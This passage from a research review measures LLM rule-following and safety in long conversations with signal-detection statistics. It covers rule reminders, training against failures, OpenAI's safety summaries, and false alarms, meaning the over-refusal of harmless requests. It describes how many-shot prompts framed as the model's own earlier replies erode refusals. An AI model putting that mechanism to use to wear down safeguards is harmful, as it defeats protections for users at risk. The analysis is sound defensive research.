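| Attention sharpening | 71% | 21.9% | 1.33 | 0.77 |

Both methods raise sensitivity and lower the threshold. The lower threshold alone would have raised H to about 69% with chunking and 61% with sharpening, so higher sensitivity explains half or a little more of each gain. Sharpening uses less compute than chunking, but it works only on models whose internals the operator can change.

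On two sets of long model responses, sharpening lowered the false-alarm rate, from 26.3% to 20.4% on one and from 24.9% to 15.8% on the other. Under the team's procedure, a text that the original classifier flags stays flagged, so extra evidence can't have caused the drop. It must come from inputs where the original output was unreadable and had counted as a false alarm. Some of the improvement in F1 therefore comes from repairing unreadable output, not from a change in sensitivity or criterion.

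### Restating the rules

Models follow some prohibitions less often as a conversation grows. For these, Gamage recommends repeating the rules before a model-specific "Safe Turn Depth", the turn at which compliance with the ban on bullet points drops to 50%. Gamage estimates this depth as 10.6 for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5. Gamage claims in the abstract that repeating the rules restores compliance, but the rules are not repeated in any of the experiment's three conditions.

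The recommended turns also come too late. In the trials with extra tool descriptions, Mistral already broke the rule in half of its reports at turn 5. Qwen's recommended turn matches the trials without those descriptions. With them, Qwen complied 10% of the time at turn 5, so no turn was safe.

Zhu and Yuan restated the rules in conversations where models had failed, and the models then complied fully in 49 of 79 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered in 53% of its failures, the lowest rate, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered in both of its failures. The models could already recite the rule in 70 of the 79 cases, so the reminder seldom supplied missing information. It more likely helped them notice that the rule applied, or led them to give it more weight against the user's latest request. A control that adds an irrelevant note instead of the rule would show how many borderline cases change after any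 change to the prompt.

The form of a reminder may also matter. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) places short reminders immediately before the model's next step, and reports that models complied noticeably more often when these were user messages than when they were system messages. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), a study of simulated characters, repeating the full character description worked slightly better than a short prompt to reflect on it. In either case, models that comply more often may also use the instructions more often where they don't apply.

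Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, measured that second rate in conversations of four to eight turns where the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules. Obeying an active rule can be treated as a hit and obeying a withdrawn one as a false alarm. Between the first and eighth turns, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with active rules fell from 88.7% to 65.3%, while its compliance with withdrawn rules stayed between about 9% and 13%. This matches a loss of sensitivity with k unchanged, although part of the drop may come from having more rules to follow at once.

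Restating the active rules should then raise H and barely change F. The team tested this on 300 conversations, using a program that kept a perfect list of the current rules and added it to every request.

| Reminder given to Llama-3.1-8B | H | F | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% | 1.96 | 1.13 |
| Active rules | 87.7% | 14.8% | 2.21 | 1.05 |
| Active rules, plus withdrawn rules marked "do not follow" | 87.1% | 38.0% | 1.44 | 0.31 |

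The prediction held for the list of active rules. Qwen2.5-7B gave a similar result, with H rising from 73.1% to 86.5% and F from 23.0% to 24.4%. Naming the withdrawn rules nearly tripled Llama's false alarms, even though the list included an instruction to ignore those rules. The two lists would have looked equally good on a test that measured only compliance with active rules.

The list also has to be correct. When the team asked Llama to write its own list before answering, the list was correct 0.3% of the time. In a separate set of 240 conversations, H fell from 79.3% to 58.7% and F rose from 10.9% to 16.2%. Outdated reminders in Zhu and Yuan's study caused the same kind of false alarm, and updating the reminders eliminated these cases.

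### Training against the failure

Varshney and Yadav also trained Llama in several ways, and their results show that the choice of training examples can affect whether training moves the threshold or improves sensitivity.

| Training | H | F | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% | 1.96 | 1.13 |
| Following rules in single requests | 84.7% | 16.4% | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Self-training on whole conversations | 85.3% | 24.6% | 1.74 | 0.69 |
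| Self-training, then penalties for breaking active rules | 88.1% | 28.4% | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| Self-training, then penalties mostly for obeying withdrawn rules | 83.4% | 9.4% | 2.29 | 1.32 |

Training on single requests made the model more likely to apply any rule but hardly changed its sensitivity (d′). After self-training, penalizing the model for breaking active rules had the same effect. Sensitivity improved only when the training also penalized false alarms, but the model then scored 6.5 percentage points lower on a standard test of following instructions in single requests.

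Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended with an appropriate reply. On their first set of harmful questions, the training cut the share of harmful replies after 48 examples in the prompt from 44–46% to 2%. Insulting replies fell from about 97% to 3% or less.

Training also flattened the curves relating the number of examples to the likelihood of a harmful reply. Anil's team had only managed to raise these curves, but neither change measures sensitivity.

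On the team's short test of false alarms, the trained model refused significantly fewer harmless requests and at least as many harmful ones, so it had not simply become stricter on short inputs. But this test puts no examples before the requests, so a model could pass it and still have learned to refuse everything that follows a series of answered harmful requests. The trained model did answer politely after dozens of examples in which harmless questions got insulting replies, so it doesn't refuse after every kind of bad example. Those examples contained no harmful requests, though, so they don't test this possibility.

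In long, harmless chats, judge models preferred the untrained model's replies more than twice as often as the trained model's. Neither model gave inappropriate replies in these chats, and the team attributes the preference to the trained model's less explanatory style. A preference test can therefore detect a drawback of training without measuring refusals.

Another of their repairs, which gives better evidence about the cause, assumes that the operator strips the standard labels for user and assistant turns from the prompt, forcing an attacker to invent substitutes. The examples and their number stayed the same, but the untrained model replied appropriately to 99–100% of the harmful questions. Length alone therefore can't explain the original failures. The examples caused those failures largely because the labels presented them as the model's own earlier replies, although a small model may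 also have had trouble reading the invented labels.

### OpenAI's results for long conversations

Two months after acknowledging that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, OpenAI published results for an updated GPT-5. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations" about suicide and self-harm. The conversations were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them.

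Reliability here is a hit rate, which alone doesn't determine d′. With H at 95%, d′ would be 3.29 if the model were equally cautious in 5% of comparable harmless conversations, and 1.64 if it were cautious in half of them. The same model scored 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, but the two sets contain different items, so the higher figure for long conversations doesn't show that length helps. OpenAI discusses false positives only when estimating how common such conversations are, where it accepts some to detect more real cases.

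The May 2026 update comes closer to restoring evidence. OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. They carry over between conversations, so they can supply facts missing from the current context. The 50% and 16% improvements mentioned in the first section apply to long single conversations and reflect the whole update, including new training. Across separate conversations, where the summaries matter most, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

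Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how much the evidence or threshold changed. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the second is twice as large on the z scale. The published check on ordinary chats doesn't include a false-alarm rate either.

If a summary works by restoring evidence, it should make the model more cautious when the earlier warning signs were real and have little effect when they were harmless. A test would need pairs of histories, such as one from a user planning to hurt someone and one from a novelist writing about such a plan, both followed by the same ambiguous request. The accuracy of the summaries would also matter, because one that describes the novelist's plot as a real plan would cause a false alarm in a later, innocent conversation. OpenAI reports average ratings of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and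 4.34 for factuality.

The experiment should test each pair with its own summary, with no summary, and with an unrelated warning of similar length. If the unrelated warning raises the model's caution as much as the correct summary does, the summaries are mainly lowering the model's threshold.
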